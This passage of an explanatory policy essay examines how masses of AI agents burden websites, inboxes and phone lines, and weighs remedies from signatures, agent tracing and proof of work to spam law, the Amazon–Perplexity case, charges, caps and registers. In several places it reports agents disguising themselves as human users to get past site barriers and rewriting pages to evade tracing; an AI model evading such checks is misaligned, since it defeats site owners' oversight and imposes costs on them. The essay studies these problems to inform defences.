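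They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, because most requests, including those from people, are unsigned. Signing therefore helps considerate companies get better access, but it doesn't expose agents whose operators want them to go unnoticed. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let a company publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate, which a site's owner could compare with the actual traffic.

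### Tracing an agent to its owner

Sometimes one badly configured agent causes most of the load. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the example of a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's API. The company can't tell from the requests whose account is behind them. The supplier of the agent's model can see the account, but it can't see the damage.

The proposed solution is to trace the agent using an invented product name or reference code as a marker. The affected company reports the problem to an authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team. That body puts the marker where the agent will read it and records when the agent does. It then asks model suppliers to search a short period of their logs around that time for the marker. Whichever supplier finds it can warn the account's owner or slow the agent down.

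In tests, the researchers recovered every reference code they had put into a conversation. Codes on web pages sometimes disappeared when software shortened the page before the model read it, but each reported visible code survived more than 60% of the time, even when a language model did the shortening. The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and an isolated set of hacking exercises, so they don't show how quickly real suppliers would respond.

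To find agents that rewrite what they read to avoid detection, the researchers used features such as a page's layout and style instead of exact codes. At one setting, this found 96.9% of marked web pages but also wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked ones. At that rate, a search of 10,000 unrelated sessions would produce about 1,060 false matches. A stricter setting lowered the false-match rate to 2% but found only 86.3% of the marked pages. Well-meaning users have no reason to evade a search, so exact codes should be enough to find their agents.

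Tracing works well for the price monitor because one owner can fix the problem. If 100,000 people's agents each visited a site ten times, tracing wouldn't help the site, because it would lead to 100,000 people who had done nothing unusual. It also doesn't work for an agent whose model runs on its owner's computer.

### Making each request cost something

A site can instead require every visitor to do a small calculation, a method known as proof of work. Adam Back proposed the best-known early version, Hashcash, in 1997 to discourage junk email. Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in 2025, uses the same idea to protect websites from crawlers that overload them.

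The site sends the visitor's browser a random string of characters. The browser adds a number to the end of the string and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The browser tries different numbers until the output starts with k zeros, which takes 2ᵏ tries on average. The site can check the answer in one try. At a million tries a second, getting 20 zeros takes about one second.

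Suppose each request needs one second of computation and renting a processor costs 4 cents an hour.

| Task | Requests | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open one page | 1 | 1 second | 0.001 cents |
| Check for a restaurant table every minute for 30 days | 43,200 | 12 hours | 48 cents |
| Copy ten million pages | 10 million | 116 days | $111 |

One person hardly notices the second's wait that the check adds, but a crawler that used to open 100 pages a second needs 100 processors to keep up that speed. Its operator loses money on any page worth less than a thousandth of a cent to them. A large AI company could easily afford $111, though, so the check mainly deters crawlers that collect pages of little value.

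The calculation does even less to deter an agent running an errand. If a restaurant table is worth $20 to the user, 48 cents is a small cost. A site can make the calculation harder, but people's browsers have to do it too. Anubis also gives a browser a cookie after it passes, so that it doesn't have to repeat the calculation on every page. If a crawler could use one cookie for 1,000 pages, copying ten million pages would cost it only 11 cents.

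The gap is wider for email. If a professor's time is worth $50 an hour, ten seconds of it is worth about 14 cents, which is 12,500 times the cost of a one-second calculation. The calculation would have to run for about three and a half hours to cost the sender that much. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004 that any calculation long enough to stop spammers would also burden many legitimate senders.

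A site that charges agents money receives the payment, whereas requiring them to do a calculation only uses up electricity. In 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system called pay per crawl, which lets a site respond to a crawler's request with a price instead of the page. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol for consent and compensation when agents visit websites.

Even a small price would discourage constant checking. At one cent per page, an agent that opens ten pages to compare hotels costs its user 10 cents, while one that checks for a restaurant table every minute costs $432 a month. One-cent fees aren't worth collecting one at a time, so some company has to add them up and pass the money on to the sites. A site also has to recognise agents before it can charge them, and agents that pose as people can read the page for free.

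Booking deposits work differently because they charge for unused tables rather than for visits. In the earlier example of six friends, an agent booked three restaurants and cancelled two on the afternoon of the meal. If each restaurant took a deposit of $10 a head and kept it when diners cancelled less than 24 hours ahead, the friends would lose $120. That would give them a reason to choose by Thursday, leaving the other two restaurants a day to fill their tables.

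With a deposit, no one has to work out whether an agent made the booking. But it does nothing about repeated checking, and it excludes diners who can't spare the money in advance.

### Blocking and verified accounts

A site owner who doesn't want any agents can try to block them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research in which a site could detect browser agents because they behaved differently from people, and a study in which tests meant to stop bots didn't reliably stop agents. A site could therefore block many agents based on how they move through its pages, but it might also block people who browse in unusual ways.

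A site that requires verified accounts doesn't need to tell agents from people. If a booking site links each account to a phone number and allows one table per mealtime, a person gets one table whether they book it by hand or send an agent. The site could also limit how often each account loads the page.

Like other caps on individual accounts, these limits don't restrict total use across all of them. They also require people to identify themselves to use services that used to be open to anyone. That may be acceptable for booking a table but not for reading about a medical condition.

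### What email shows

Email had this problem long before there were AI agents on the web. Large mailbox providers deal with it partly through sender reputation, a judgement based on how recipients have reacted to a sender's earlier messages. Google Cloud tells developers that when people mark a message as spam, Gmail treats this as a strong signal that the sender's future messages will be spam too.

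For this to be fair, Gmail has to know who sent each message. Bulk senders must therefore use SPF and DKIM, standards that let the receiving server check that a message came from the domain it names. Web Bot Auth would do a similar job for visits to websites, but the web has no shared equivalent of the spam button.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* gives the current rules for bulk senders:

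| Rule | Current figure |
|---|---|
| Who is a bulk sender | Anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts in 24 hours |
| Share of messages reported as spam | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% or higher |
| Regaining access to help with delivery problems | Seven days in a row below 0.3% |
| Unsubscribing from marketing email | One click, honoured within 48 hours |

Google adds up messages from the same primary domain, so a company can't avoid the threshold by sending half its email from a subdomain. A sender that reaches the threshold once is permanently treated as a bulk sender. In November 2025 Google began enforcing the requirements more strictly, including by rejecting messages. Yahoo has similar rules, and since May 2025 Microsoft has required authentication from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer addresses.

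A platform that sends 6,000 emails a day has a spam rate of 0.1% if six are reported as spam and 0.3% if 18 are. Google says delivery already suffers above 0.1%, so a handful of annoyed recipients can affect the whole platform by each reporting one email. Recipients had no say in an agent's rating in the training described earlier, but Gmail adds up their spam reports and uses the total to judge the sender.

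The system still misses much of what agents might send. If iLands's 27,000 agents each sent one email a week, they would send about 3,900 a day, which is below the bulk threshold even if every recipient used Gmail. People could still report those emails, but the stricter requirements wouldn't apply.

Agents that send from their owners' own email accounts are even harder to judge by the total number of emails they send. If 100,000 festival organisers each have an agent send three emails a day, professors receive 300,000 a day in total, but no sender is close to 5,000. GMass, which sells software for sending email campaigns through Gmail, tells customers that spreading a campaign over several accounts makes it nearly impossible for any one account to reach that number. Spreading emails this way wouldn't avoid Google's rule if the accounts shared a company's domain, but unconnected organisers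 generally don't share one.

Google's requirements for bulk senders also apply only to messages sent to personal Gmail accounts. A professor whose university uses Google Workspace, the version for organisations, still has a spam filter but isn't covered by those requirements. A simple defence is to filter messages from strangers into a separate folder and read them once a week. This prevents interruptions and keeps students' questions on the first screen of the inbox, but the strangers' messages still take just as long to read.

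### What the defences cost other people

Every defence that makes access harder for agents also affects some people. A calculation that takes one second on a new laptop would take ten seconds on an old phone that runs ten times slower. People who turn off JavaScript for privacy or security may not be able to run the check at all. At the error rates in the University of Bamberg study mentioned earlier, a shop with 10,000 visits a day from people would wrongly obstruct 700 to 1,500 of those visits.

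Blocking can also keep out agents that help people who struggle to use a website themselves. Sites that admit only agents they recognize are especially likely to block those from small companies, because they have no record of how those agents behave.

Small sites may come to depend on a few large companies for these decisions. Someone who runs a local history site can't keep up with new ways of disguising bots and will probably buy protection or use a free service. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that one large network now blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements if the site's domain is new to the network, so an owner who never looks at the settings turns away agents without having decided to. Open standards could reduce this dependence, since a site can check a Web Bot Auth signature itself. But even the Web Bot Auth draft comes from one engineer at Cloudflare and one at Google,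 two companies that already control much of the access to websites and inboxes.

Protecting one site can also shift load to others. Suppose agents send 1,000 recipe requests a second, spread evenly over 100 cookery sites, so that each gets ten. If 90 sites block agents and all the traffic moves to the other ten, those sites get 100 requests a second each. A site with one server that can build ten pages a second would fail, even though the total number of requests hadn't increased. The 90 owners acted reasonably, but they imposed an externality on the other ten. Limiting the request rate shifts less traffic than blocking agents completely, because each site still serves the requests it can handle.

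### Can a site refuse a user's agent?

If an agent keeps getting past a site's blocks, the site's owner can sue. In the main American case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged in November 2025 that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

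Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The court followed the precedent of Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which a company had used Facebook with its users' permission but against Facebook's wishes.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer then contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law.

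The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court had said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The case has gone back to the district court, which has not issued a final judgment.

The ruling is narrow. Amazon doesn't have to let agents in and can still try to block them. The ruling also leaves open claims based on contract or other kinds of harm. The result might be different for an agent that contacts sites directly from its provider's servers, as a cloud browser does. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that Perplexity could still lose on other grounds. In a comment on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007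 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets.

Even without this ruling, the federal law would be poorly suited to diffuse harms. A company that sues under it has to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. If a thousand expensive requests cost a site 10 cents, server costs alone would reach that figure only after 50 million requests. A provider's agents could together make that many, but if each user counts as the one accessing the site, no ordinary user would make nearly enough.

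Amazon argued that the assistant harmed its customers because it might not choose the best product or price, but the court found this evidence weak. A small site whose server is failing has a stronger reason to turn agents away, but that reason supports limiting traffic rather than banning every agent.

Websites can still set conditions in their terms of service, and the court said its decision didn't affect Amazon's right to do so. Users could then be responsible for breaking those conditions. Goldman warns that if courts enforce such terms strictly, people may face legal trouble for visiting sites whose terms they haven't read, but without strict enforcement, a site that has clearly refused agents may have little legal support against them.

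## Which laws and public rules could limit the total?

At $50 an hour, the ten seconds a professor loses to an unwanted email are worth about 14 cents, far too little to sue over. It also isn't obvious whom to sue, since the user asked for a speaker, the platform sent the email and another company's model picked the professor. Someone who lost much more would still have to show that the sender broke a law. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a former employee sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff. California's Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails hadn't damaged or slowed its computers, and it did not count the staff's lost time as harm to the computers. Lawmakers have regulated some kinds of mass contact directly, mostly with salespeople and ticket resellers in mind.

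### Email and phone calls in the United States

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 sets no limit on how many emails anyone may send. It requires honest sender details, a postal address and a way to opt out, and senders must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. Fines can exceed $50,000 per email, but only regulators, state officials and internet providers can bring a case.

The act mainly covers email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service. That includes the iLands agents' sales pitches but not AI Village's thank-you emails, and probably not an invitation to speak at a festival. An opt-out binds only the sender whose product the email promotes, so a professor who hears from 40 sellers may have to opt out 40 times. US states can't easily add a cap, because the act overrides state laws on commercial email except those that deal with falsehood or deception.

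The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most artificial-voice calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has consented. It lets the recipient claim $500 per call, so even a trivial loss is worth suing over. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, confirmed that "artificial" includes voices generated by AI. Courts may read the act differently, since the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial judges need not follow the commission's interpretation.

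An agent that phones a restaurant's landline mostly falls outside these rules, because the ban on artificial voices covers homes, mobile phones and a few special lines, but not ordinary business landlines. A restaurant that publishes a mobile number for bookings has arguably consented to booking calls. The ban does cover emergency lines, including those of hospitals and doctors' offices, except in real emergencies. But it doesn't apply when a human contractor makes the same call for an agent, because the voice isn't artificial, even though the call takes up the line for just as long.

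One clause of the 1991 act does address crowding, by forbidding the use of an automatic dialling system to tie up two or more lines of a business at once. However, the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the term covers only systems that generate numbers randomly or in sequence, so the clause doesn't apply to an agent that looks up a restaurant's number.

### Tickets and restaurant tables

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to bypass the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their purchase limits. The seller sets the limit, so no official has to decide how many tickets are too many. An ordinary user's agent can break this law if it evades a limit, even if the user never resells the tickets. But the act covers only events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't protect restaurants.

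New York passed a separate law on restaurant reservations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024 to end a "predatory black market", according to Spectrum News 13's *Hochul signs bill on third party restaurant reservations* (2024). The restaurant association NYSRA had supported it as a way to stop bots from booking tables and reselling them at high prices.

The New York State Senate's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations* (2025) bars outside booking services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's tables without a written agreement. It doesn't mention bots or limit how many tables a service may book. It also doesn't ban resale outright, as Mondaq's *New York curbs scalping of restaurant reservations* points out.

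Jackson (2026) asked in October whether the law applies to agents, in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* An AI booking app seems to count as an outside booking service, because the definition includes any internet service that "arranges for" a reservation. But an app that only books what its user asks for may not be listing or selling anything. An app that advertises tables at a named restaurant would be easier to prosecute, because the advertising looks like promotion. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

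Even if the law applies, its fines are at most $1,000 per restaurant per day, regardless of the number of bookings. A service that listed one table at each of 50 restaurants for 30 days could owe $1.5 million, while one that sold 500 tables at a single restaurant in one day might owe only $1,000.

The law also does not cover repeated checking. Jackson describes an entrepreneur whose agent looked for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib "hundreds of times every hour of the day". The entrepreneur was a customer, not a booking service, and Resy stopped the checking by banning the account.

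### Britain, the European Union and Muse

British and EU rules require consent for most marketing emails to individuals, while the US CAN-SPAM Act requires only an opt-out. But the British rule doesn't protect companies and similar bodies, which include most universities, so it usually doesn't cover a professor's university address. None of these rules apply to a call to book a table, because it isn't marketing.

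Under the Communications Act 2003, the British telecoms regulator Ofcom can fine anyone up to £2 million for persistently using a phone network in a way that causes others unnecessary annoyance or inconvenience. The calls needn't be marketing, and Ofcom can look at the pattern instead of judging each call alone. It has used the power mainly against call centres whose dialling machines made silent calls. If fifty users' agents rang the same restaurant, Ofcom would have to show that the platform, rather than the users, made the calls, because no single user would have called persistently.

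The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI. Dave Strauss's caller disclosed that it was a bot only when asked, so such a rule might have saved him a few seconds, but it wouldn't reduce the number of calls. The act also requires suppliers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", a term broad enough to include harm from a model's wide reach, but the code that suppliers follow concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

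British regulators responded to Muse before and during its launch. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) persuaded Meta to make its terms fairer to consumers. It also reminded suppliers that they must put "their customers" at the heart of design. A restaurant that gets calls from Muse isn't Meta's customer in this sense, and the user may benefit from having the agent call as often as it takes to get a table.

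Business Quarter reports that the data protection regulator, the ICO, reminded Meta of its duties towards people who don't use Muse but whose data it handles. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which covers the technology, users' experience and feedback, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). That description doesn't include the number of calls or bookings, but such a scheme could easily cover it.

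### Dividing responsibility

CAN-SPAM allows more than one person to be responsible for the same email, including someone who pays or persuades another to send it. It exempts companies that merely carry a message, but only if somebody else chose the recipients or supplied the addresses. An ordinary email service meets that condition, but an agent platform might not if its software chose the recipients. No well-known case has tested this.

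It would be sensible for legal responsibility for agents, like moral responsibility, to depend mainly on whether the user or the platform chose how many people to contact. A model supplier that doesn't run the platform would bear less responsibility, because it can't stop an agent's emails from going out.

Courts have also divided liability for harm among companies. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), women were harmed by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, but couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. By analogy, three platforms that sent 60%, 30% and 10% of the agent traffic during a website's outage could pay those shares of the cost. But the manufacturers in Sindell had allegedly sold a defective drug, whereas each platform's requests may have been lawful. A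 legislature would first have to make it unlawful to exceed some total amount of traffic.

### A charge for each action

A government could charge for each email or call from an agent to a stranger. Somebody would have to pay this charge with real money, unlike the reward penalty described earlier, so it would also affect agents whose developers had never trained them to hold back.

The first problem is what to measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* considers taxes on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and on requests to a model. Tokens and requests are easy to count, but they are poor measures of harm to strangers.

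| Task | Tokens | Strangers' time | Token tax | Charge of 14 cents per unsolicited email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a long report for the user | 200,000 | none | 20 cents | none |
| Write to one professor | 5,000 | 10 seconds | 0.5 cents | 14 cents |
| Send one letter to 50 professors | 10,000 | about 8 minutes | 1 cent | $7 |

The token tax is highest for the one task that doesn't bother anyone. It also wouldn't apply to agents that people run on their own computers, and could encourage more people to run them that way.

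A charge on the email itself would match the harm much more closely, and the platform could collect it from the user. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* argues for charging close to the final user when harm grows with use and people can switch to something less harmful. The organiser in the last row, for example, might write to three professors for 42 cents instead. The government would still need a workable definition of an unsolicited email. If it exempted each agent's first five emails, some users would set up ten agents to send fifty emails without charge.

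Phone calls are easier to count because phone companies already record them, but the right charge depends heavily on how busy the line is. On the booking line described earlier, one extra call makes other callers wait 45 seconds longer in total when the line gets 20 calls an hour, and 6 hours 20 minutes longer when it gets 57. If their time is worth $50 an hour, the charge should be about 63 cents at the lower call rate and $317 at the higher one.

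The economist Martin Weitzman explained in 1974 when a charge works better than a cap. A slightly wrong charge does little damage if each additional act causes about the same harm as the last. A cap is safer when the harm from each additional act rises steeply, because a charge set slightly too low can then be disastrous. This reasoning favours charges for emails that only take up attention, and caps for phone lines and servers near their limits.

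The charge wouldn't compensate the professor, because tax revenue goes to the government unless a law directs it elsewhere. Sending a recipient 14 cents would probably cost more than 14 cents, but the revenue could fund a shared opt-out service.

### A total cap, as for a river

US water law shows how a regulator can divide a total among many sources. Under the Clean Water Act, a state that finds a river too polluted must work out the most of each pollutant the river can take and still meet its quality standard. It then divides this total maximum daily load, or TMDL:

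TMDL = limits for sources with permits + an allowance for all other sources + a margin of safety

Sewage works and factories need permits, so officials can enforce their limits. The other sources include farm runoff and natural pollution. The margin covers uncertainty about how the pollutant affects the river.

A clinic's phone line could work the same way. Suppose the line can handle 60 calls an hour, and the standard is that callers spend no more than six minutes on the phone on average. The queue formula used earlier then gives a maximum of 50 calls an hour.

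| Part of the total | River | Clinic's phone line |
|---|---|---|
| Sources with permits | Sewage works and factories | Three agent platforms: 5, 3 and 2 calls |
| Other sources | Farm runoff and natural pollution | 35 calls from people and 3 from agents on private computers |
| Margin of safety | Part of the load left unused | 2 calls |

Water regulators must also allow for the seasons, and a clinic would need a lower limit for agents at 8am than at 3pm.

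The largest such plan, for Chesapeake Bay, dates from 2010 and limits nitrogen to about 186 million pounds a year, divided among six states and Washington, D.C. Sewage works made large cuts, but the region missed its 2025 deadline, largely because of farm runoff, which the federal permit system mostly doesn't cover. Agents on private computers would present the same difficulty, since they could use up the margin left in the total even if platforms kept to their limits.

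The equivalent of the river is harder to identify when the harm is to attention or trust. A phone line has a measurable capacity and belongs to one clinic. A professor's inbox also has a limit, but only the professor knows roughly what it is, and regulators can't study hundreds of millions of inboxes. Trust in strangers' messages has no boundary, because a bad email from one platform can make its reader ignore emails from every other platform.

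A national cap on agents' emails would avoid setting a limit for each person. But like a cap on one platform's total, it wouldn't prevent too many emails from reaching the same recipient. Letting platforms trade their allowances has the same weakness unless each allowance applies to one recipient. Caps therefore seem most practical for a limited number of important services, such as emergency lines, visa offices and clinics. England has only about 6,000 general practices, and each could publish its own limit instead of waiting for a regulator to study it.

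A regulator also has to decide who gets the allowances. If it allocates them by past traffic, the companies that caused the most crowding get the most, and a new platform gets nothing. It could keep some for newcomers or sell them all at auction, but an auction favours rich companies.

### A register of people who refuse contact

The US National Do Not Call Registry lists more than 250 million phone numbers that most telemarketers must not call, but criminals ignore it. Evasion would matter less under a similar rule for AI agents, because diffuse harms come from well-meaning users and legitimate platforms, which are the most likely to obey.

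Existing do-not-call registers cover only marketing calls, so a restaurant that joined Britain's register for businesses would still get booking calls from agents. Most restaurants want bookings and may object to automated calls only between 6pm and 9pm. A useful register would have to record conditions like this as well as complete refusals.

CAN-SPAM required the Federal Trade Commission to study a Do Not Email list. The commission advised against it in 2004, warning that spammers could use the list to find working addresses and that there was no reliable way to tell who had sent an email. Sender authentication has since become much more common, and the yes-or-no lookup service described earlier would not hand out the list.

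Regulators can't rely on recipients' complaints alone to enforce limits. Britain's data protection regulator fined a company £190,000 in August 2026 for making 758,053 marketing calls to people on the national no-call register, according to MLex's *UK company selling nuisance call blockers to elderly fined by data watchdog* (2026). Those calls led to only 20 complaints, about one for every 38,000 calls, although people described some of the callers as aggressive. Polite AI agents would probably draw even fewer complaints. The fine was about 25p per call, which might be less than a sales call earns.

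A register can also move the burden to people who haven't joined. If 27,000 weekly emails go to 675 people and 300 of them join the register, the other 375 could get 72 each instead of 40. A register therefore works better alongside a cap on emails to each recipient.

### Duties to count and report

Governments could require large platforms to publish how many unsolicited emails and calls their agents make, how many bookings they cancel late, and the largest number of contacts any one person or business received. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Muse had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada by 9 November. If each user booked one table a month through Muse, it would make more than 11 million bookings a month, and no public authority would know how many restaurants struggled to cope.

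Reporting can change behaviour even without a limit. Since the late 1980s, many US factories have had to disclose the toxic chemicals they release. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half in about a decade, though part of the fall came from changes in how companies estimated them.

Separate audits miss harms that add up across companies. A regulator could detect these harms by legally requiring every large platform to use the same coded identifiers, and then combining the platforms' figures.

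| Instrument | What the authority must know | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | The harm of one more act | Email, where each message costs a similar amount of time | One rate can't suit both quiet and busy phone lines |
| Divided cap | The capacity of each line or site | Phone lines and servers | Misses agents on private computers |
| Register | Who refuses contact, and when | People who want no contact from agents | Can move the burden to others |
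| Reporting | What platforms' agents did | Finding out where harm occurs | Doesn't limit anything by itself |

Reporting requirements are the natural place to start, because a charge or a cap would otherwise be based on guesses. Emergency lines are an exception, since people could die while regulators wait for good data.

### Managing a commons without a regulator

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many shared resources that had survived without the private ownership or government control Hardin thought they needed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Anyone could check whether villagers followed the rule by counting the cows in their barns.

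Ostrom found that lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, and users who helped make the rules and could monitor one another. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. A hundred thousand festival organisers who have never met lack these conditions, but a few dozen agent platforms might meet them, since they could agree on a limit, check one another's figures and cut off a member that kept exceeding it.

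Platforms differ from Törbel's villagers, who suffered when their own pasture failed, because a platform doesn't lose the professor's ten seconds. Platforms do lose if people stop reading agents' emails altogether, so they have some reason to protect trust, but they have much less reason to protect a clinic's phone line. Recipients would therefore need a say in the rules, and competition authorities would need to take care in allowing agreements between rivals.

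Markets are another possibility. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents could spend in auctions for shared resources. In one example, two agents want the same holiday accommodation. One pays the other to give way, and the agent that gave way can later spend the payment on something its user cares about more.

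Suppose two users each have 100 credits and want the last table on Friday. One is celebrating an anniversary and bids 60, while the other would be nearly as happy to eat on Saturday and bids 20. The first gets the table, and the second keeps all 100 credits for another occasion. Neither gains an advantage by checking the page every minute. The aim is that no user would prefer another's purchases and remaining credits to their own.

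Equal budgets wouldn't make the contest entirely fair. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more cleverly, and people without agents would need another way to take part. Restaurants could set aside tables for them. The system would also have to stop people from opening extra accounts to get more credits.

An auction suits tables and appointments because the people who lose out are mostly other bidders. With email, the professor bears the harm but isn't bidding. If ten agents bid for the right to send the professor one email, the auction identifies the agent willing to pay the most, but not whether the professor wants any email at all. To account for that, the professor would have to set a minimum price and keep the payment.

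### The case against new rules

New rules could hurt small senders most. If counting and reporting cost every platform $50,000 a year, a company that sends 100 million emails a year would pay 0.05 cents per email, while one that sends 100,000 would pay 50 cents. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* argues that a tax is easier on small firms than most AI regulation because these firms already file tax returns. Exempting small platforms would also help, as long as large ones couldn't split themselves up to qualify.

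Rules on email can restrict speech. In 2008 Virginia's Supreme Court struck down a state anti-spam law because it also banned anonymous bulk emails about politics and religion. A US law that extended CAN-SPAM to every unsolicited email, including the festival's invitation, could face a similar challenge. A charge of 14 cents per email is trivial for a company selling software, but a residents' group writing to 10,000 people would owe $1,400.

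New technology may also make a detailed rule obsolete. Congress defined automatic diallers in 1991 by the machines telemarketers used then, so the clause on tying up business lines does little about agents today. A rule that defined agents by the tools they use in 2026 could become outdated just as quickly. Limits on the number of calls a business receives would last longer, because they don't depend on how anyone makes the calls.

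Filters and prices may be enough. Spam kept growing for years after CAN-SPAM took effect, and inboxes stayed usable mainly because filters improved. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) reports that websites are already restricting agents, and restaurants can charge deposits. Businesses can adapt these measures faster than legislators can change a law, and they know how much agent traffic they want.

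This argument is fairly strong for restaurants and shops, which can also turn unwanted agents away. It is weaker for a doctor's surgery, which can't charge patients a deposit for phoning and may not be able to tell whether a caller is an agent ringing for a sick person who can't use the phone.
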